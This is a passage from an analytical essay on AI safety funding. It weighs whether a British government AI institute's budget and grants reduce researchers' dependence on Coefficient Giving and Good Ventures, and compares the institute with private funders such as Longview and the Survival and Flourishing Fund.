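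The best case for the claim is the institute's size rather than its grants. With about $90 million a year, it had more money for AI safety in 2025 than any philanthropic funder except Coefficient. Its more than 100 technical staff can work on AI risks without asking a foundation for money, and they wouldn't lose their jobs if Good Ventures changed its mind. They can also disagree with the big donors about which risks matter. Before the institute existed, people who wanted to do this work outside a company had far fewer ways to do it without philanthropic money.

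The grants also reached people whom philanthropic funders might never have found, such as the economists and statisticians in the Alignment Project. If a group limits the share of its income that comes from Good Ventures, a small public grant can also allow it to accept more money from that foundation.

The best reply is that a government laboratory can't replace what these donors pay for. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy's AI team supported policy advocacy in the United States and research on digital sentience (whether AI systems could have feelings), according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. A British government body is unlikely to pay people to lobby American politicians and would find it awkward to fund campaigns against its own ministers' policies, so groups that do such work depend on private donors however large the institute becomes.

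The institute can also change its plans, as it did when it dropped the second round of the Alignment Project. A researcher who had turned down a foundation's money to wait for that round would have received money from neither. Few other governments could replace the institute's funding. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the best-funded agency of its kind and puts the budget of its American equivalent at $10 million a year.

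The case for the institute is stronger for total research, and the reply is stronger for grants. The institute should reassure someone who worries that a few donors decide which risks anyone studies, but not someone who worries about whether a small non-profit could survive a rejection from Coefficient.

A fund with few donors can still involve more people in its decisions. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund used 12 evaluators in three separate tracks to advise a single donor, Tallinn, though he decided how much weight each evaluator got.

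More private donors would probably do more than the institute to spread the risk. Longview Philanthropy, Sim and colleagues (2025) argued in *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors* that gaps left by existing funders could make a new donor's gift several times more valuable than theirs. Longview has an interest in saying this because it advises such donors, but a group that Coefficient has rejected or can't fully fund would have good reason to agree.

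In 2025 Coefficient Giving more than doubled the amount it directed for donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million across all causes. The increase alone was more than $100 million, while the institute awarded at most about $26 million. Coefficient now depends less on Good Ventures, but its staff still recommend the grants, so researchers are no less dependent on Coefficient.

The institute would have had to award about $210 million (£156 million) in 2025 to bring Coefficient's share of that year's AI safety grants below half. That is more than twice the institute's budget for the year.
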